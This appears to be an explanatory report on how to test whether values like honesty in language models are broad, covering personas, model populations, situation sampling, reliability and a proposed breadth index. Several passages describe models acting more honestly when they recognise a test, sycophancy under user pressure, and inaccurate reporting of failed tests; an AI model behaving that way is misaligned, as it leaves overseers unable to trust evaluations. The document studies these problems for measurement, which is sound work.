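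The right unit to test depends on the decision the test will inform, so a tester doesn't have to settle where the mind is. A company deploys certain weights with a certain system prompt and scaffold, so it should test that combination. A developer who wants to know how the weights behave under any prompt should test many prompts and treat them as conditions of measurement. A single conversation is a less convenient unit because earlier answers affect later ones, but the tester can copy the conversation and give each copy a different task.

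Personas that share weights are not independent individuals. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built 17 characters that differ only in their written descriptions. When asked what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, a skeptical character and an earnest one both suggested a calm, direct talk, in nearly the same words. The skeptical one added that the user should collect evidence and then go to a manager. This is only a case study, but it suggests that tests of the 17 characters are partly repeated tests of the same model.

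### Simulated people

Researchers also use personas to stand in for real people, so it matters how consistent real people are. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user from three different forums, and had GPT-4o estimate 26 traits and values from each post. They attributed 74% of the variance in these estimates to differences within a person and 26% to differences between people.

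The 26% between-person share could be almost entirely due to chance. Suppose users don't differ at all and single posts have a variance of 1. Averages of three posts will still vary, with a variance of 1/3, so an uncorrected calculation gives a between-person share of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that 26% is probably an upper limit. They argue that noise can't explain their result because the share was similar for all 26 traits, but chance alone would also give about 25% for every trait.

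After correcting for this, Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, put the between-person share at about 1% for the Big Five. Two methods of scoring the same posts correlated at only .06 on the average trait, so the scores were probably too poor to detect lasting differences, and the 1% figure doesn't show that people lack traits. The diary studies noted earlier give 18% to 33%.

Harry and Feng then had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the users from fixed written profiles. Differences between characters made up 91% of the variance when the prompt contained only the profile, and 80% when it also mentioned the forum. The characters are far more consistent than people because the prompt repeats the same profile every time. A researcher who treated them as individuals could mistake a repeated instruction for a broad trait. But the result depends on the task. In Yost and colleagues' study,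 simulated police officers chose between actions instead of giving ratings, and the persona accounted for less than 4% of the variance.

Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce what is specific to a real person in a particular situation, however large the model. The output depends only on the persona, the situation and chance, so if the persona contains no information about how this person departs from others of the same type, the output can't correlate with those departures. The proof applies only when the persona lacks that information, and Harry and Feng accept that a profile based on someone's behaviour in many situations could contain it. The proof is also about imitating people, so it sets no limit on how broad a model's own values can be.

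### Is there a population of models?

A correlation between honesty with customers and honesty about code describes one group of models and may differ in another. Psychologists can draw a sample from a known population, such as adults in one country. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, ask what the equivalent population would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from a few pretrained models.

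Related models add less information than their number suggests. If a study has *n* models in families of *m*, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average the models are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Forty models in families of five, with a correlation of .6, are worth 40/3.4, or about 12. Even this is optimistic, because different companies train on much of the same text with similar methods.

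Researchers therefore have to choose a population, which affects their results. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* excludes models fine-tuned for one task and snapshots taken during training. Those exclusions make sense for comparing products, but someone studying how values develop might want the training snapshots.

Many practical questions can be answered without considering a wider population of models. A company choosing between six models can treat them as the complete set, and counting the situations where a model is honest enough requires only that model. Claims about models in general do require a population, for example the claim that models that are honest with customers tend to be honest about code. Such claims are very uncertain when they are based on only a handful of models, as Gringras found with five.

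### What is a sample of situations?

Fleeson could sample the situations in people's lives by asking them questions at different times of day. A language model has no daily life apart from its users' requests, and a tester can write any number of prompts. The number and mixture of situations in a test may therefore reflect only what was easy to write. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a well-known knowledge test, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all the questions in these two subjects, law counts for 85% of the score.

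Testers can reduce this problem by describing the set of situations before they write prompts. For honesty, they might list the kinds of work, the downside of telling the truth, who would be harmed by a lie, and how hard the user pushes. They can then write several situations for each combination and decide how much weight each gets. Testers can find common situations in usage records, but they must add serious ones that are rare. Brennan and Cheong recommend pairing every scenario in which a user applies pressure with a calm version, because sycophancy is a change in the answer under pressure. Their own set has 15 prompts for six settings, which is too few to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of a particular prompt.

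Testers also have to decide what the value requires in each situation. Different answers may all be right, as with TRAIT's advice about hobbies, and identical behaviour can be a fault. When Harry and colleagues described users of six psychological types to three models, the answers changed little between types, so a distressed user got much the same answer as a driven one. A test that scored similar answers higher would rate these models as consistent.

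Testing a model in a set of situations can't show how it would behave in every possible situation, and tests for people have the same limit. A finding that a model is honest in twelve particular kinds of work is still useful to anyone who needs a model for one of them.

### Do human trait names apply?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They see two separate problems. The test may lack measurement invariance between people and models. The trait itself may also not apply to models, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives, so a trait such as anxiety may mean nothing in a model.

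They also warn against reading too much into a model's average scores looking human. In one large sample, people's average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. On a balanced questionnaire, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 3, so its scores will look human too.

These objections are strong against questionnaires about feelings but weaker against tests of conduct. When a model reports whether a software test passed, researchers can check the report against the result. They can call an accurate report honest in this limited sense without assuming anything about what the model feels. The word "honest" can still mislead, because readers expect an honest person to keep promises and return lost wallets. "Reports failed tests accurately" is a safer label until there is evidence of broader honesty.

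New tests written for AI can also be invalid. Contreras asked about things language models actually do, but the answers still didn't predict behaviour. Sühr and colleagues mention the risk that a new benchmark may correlate with older ones only because they all reflect how much computing power went into pretraining. Tests of honesty could correlate for a similar reason if more capable models simply make fewer mistakes in their reports.

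### When a model recognizes the test

Hartshorne and May hid their tests because children who knew about them might have behaved better. Models' questionnaire answers show a similar effect, which *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) attributes to an implicit awareness of the assessment. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, models do not claim less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but show them when prompted indirectly.

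Test recognition is a particular danger for claims about breadth. Suppose a model is honest only when a task looks like a test. If a tester tried it in twelve kinds of work and every task looked like a test, the model would be honest in all twelve. The results would not reveal the problem, and a generalizability coefficient could be close to 1. Adding a thirteenth kind of work would not help if it also looked like a test.

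Testers can vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same, for instance by using realistic files instead of an obviously invented company. They can also take tasks from real use and compare the results with records of ordinary work. Checking whether the model mentions a test isn't enough, because it may recognize one without saying so.

### What is easier with models than with people

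In other ways, language models suit these methods better than people do. People get tired, remember earlier questions and change between sessions. A tester can reset a model before each question, so no answer affects the next, and can give exact copies of the model different versions of the same task. Despite their criticism of human tests, Sühr and colleagues see this kind of direct experiment as a major advantage.

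*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) shows that researchers can collect far more data from language models than from any one person. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and concreteness, five times each, which gave about 75 million ratings. Agreement between the models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and individual models' own reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9%. In simulations without such individual reactions, the second share never exceeded 0.033% by chance.

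The models' peculiarities were therefore real, and they weren't just a general preference for high or low numbers, which is the bias Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaires. But rating the word "honest" is very different from admitting a mistake, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the ratings predict behaviour. Their study was precise but, like Hung's, covered only a small group of models.

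### A value that every model shares

A more basic limitation is that trait statistics describe differences between individuals, so they could fail to detect a value that every model held equally strongly.

Psychologists know a version of this problem from laboratory tasks. People take longer to name the colour of blue ink when the word it spells is "red", and this delay, the Stroop effect, is one of the easiest results in psychology to reproduce. Yet people's scores often don't keep the same order when they repeat the task, according to *Reliability and statistical power*. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone between sessions, reliability is

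$$\frac{\text{variance between individuals}}{\text{variance between individuals} + \text{error variance}}$$

Suppose a test of honesty has an error variance of 4. If the variance between models is 100, the reliability is 100/104, or .96. If better training makes all the models very honest and reduces the variance between them to 1, the reliability falls to 1/5, or .20, and the test seems to measure almost nothing. Reliability is higher when models differ more, whereas experimenters prefer small differences, because an effect is easier to establish when everyone shows it to the same degree.

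Comparing a trained model with a copy that received the same amount of other training avoids the problem. If the copy is honest 60% of the time and the trained model 98%, the training had a large effect, even if every competitor's model also reaches 98%.

### An index for one trained model

The following index is this reference's own illustration, not an established statistic. Let *d* be the effect of training in one situation, meaning the trained model's rate of honest answers minus the copy's. For *J* situations, the index is the squared mean effect divided by the mean squared effect:

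$$B = \frac{\bar{d}^{\,2}}{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j d_j^2}$$

Suppose the effects in six situations are .6, .5, .4, .1, 0 and .1. Their mean is .283, and the square of that mean is .080. The mean of their squares is .132, so the index is .080/.132, or .61. If all six effects were .283, the mean would be the same and the index would be 1.

The mean squared effect equals the squared mean plus the variance of the effects. The index is therefore the part of the effect that is common to all situations, much like the common share in generalizability theory, but it requires only one trained model and its copy. The choice of situations matters a great deal:

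| Effects of training | Mean effect | Index |
|---|---|---|
| .6, .5, .4, .1, 0, .1 | .28 | .61 |
| .6 in one situation, 0 in five | .10 | .17 |
| Only the first three situations: .6, .5, .4 | .50 | .97 |
| The original six and six more with no effect | .14 | .30 |

A developer could raise the index from .61 to .97 by leaving out the situations where training did little, so testers should choose the situations before testing. If the six situations are a random sample from a larger set, .61 is slightly too high for that set. Sampling inflates the squared mean by the variance of the effects (.062 when estimated for the larger set) divided by six. Subtracting this from the squared mean lowers the index to .070/.132, or .53.

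Sampling noise usually makes the effect look narrower than it is. With 50 answers from each copy in each situation, and rates near 50%, the noise variance of each effect is about .25/50 + .25/50 = .01. This adds .01 to the mean squared effect but only .01/6 to the squared mean. A perfectly even effect of .1 would then give an index of about .0117/.0200, or .58. Testers can correct for this by subtracting each amount from its term before dividing, or they can collect more answers. With 1,000 answers from each copy in each situation, the uncorrected index would be about .96. When the effects are too small to distinguish from noise, the index means little even after correction. The effects also vary by chance from one training run to another, and only repeating the training can show by how much.

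Response bias can instead make a change look broad. Suppose training only makes a model more likely to report failures. If every task includes a failed test, the model will seem more honest in all of them. Testers therefore also need tasks in which every test passed, where the same bias produces false reports. Suppose honesty raises the rate of correct reports by *v*, while the bias raises it by *b* when a test failed and lowers it by *b* when all passed. The total changes are then *v* + *b* and *v* − *b*, which average to *v*. Each situation needs both kinds of task. If some situations had only tasks with failures and others only tasks without them, the bias would raise the score in the first group and lower it in the second, and the value would look narrow.

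Some problems remain even with balanced tasks. Training may teach a model to recognize tests, and comparing it with its copy doesn't remove that effect. The index also ignores the size and direction of the change, so it equals 1 even if honesty falls by two percentage points in every situation. And if the copy was already honest with 95% of customers, training could add at most five percentage points there, which would lower the index even if the trained model were honest in every situation. Testers should therefore report the trained model's rate in each situation along with the index.
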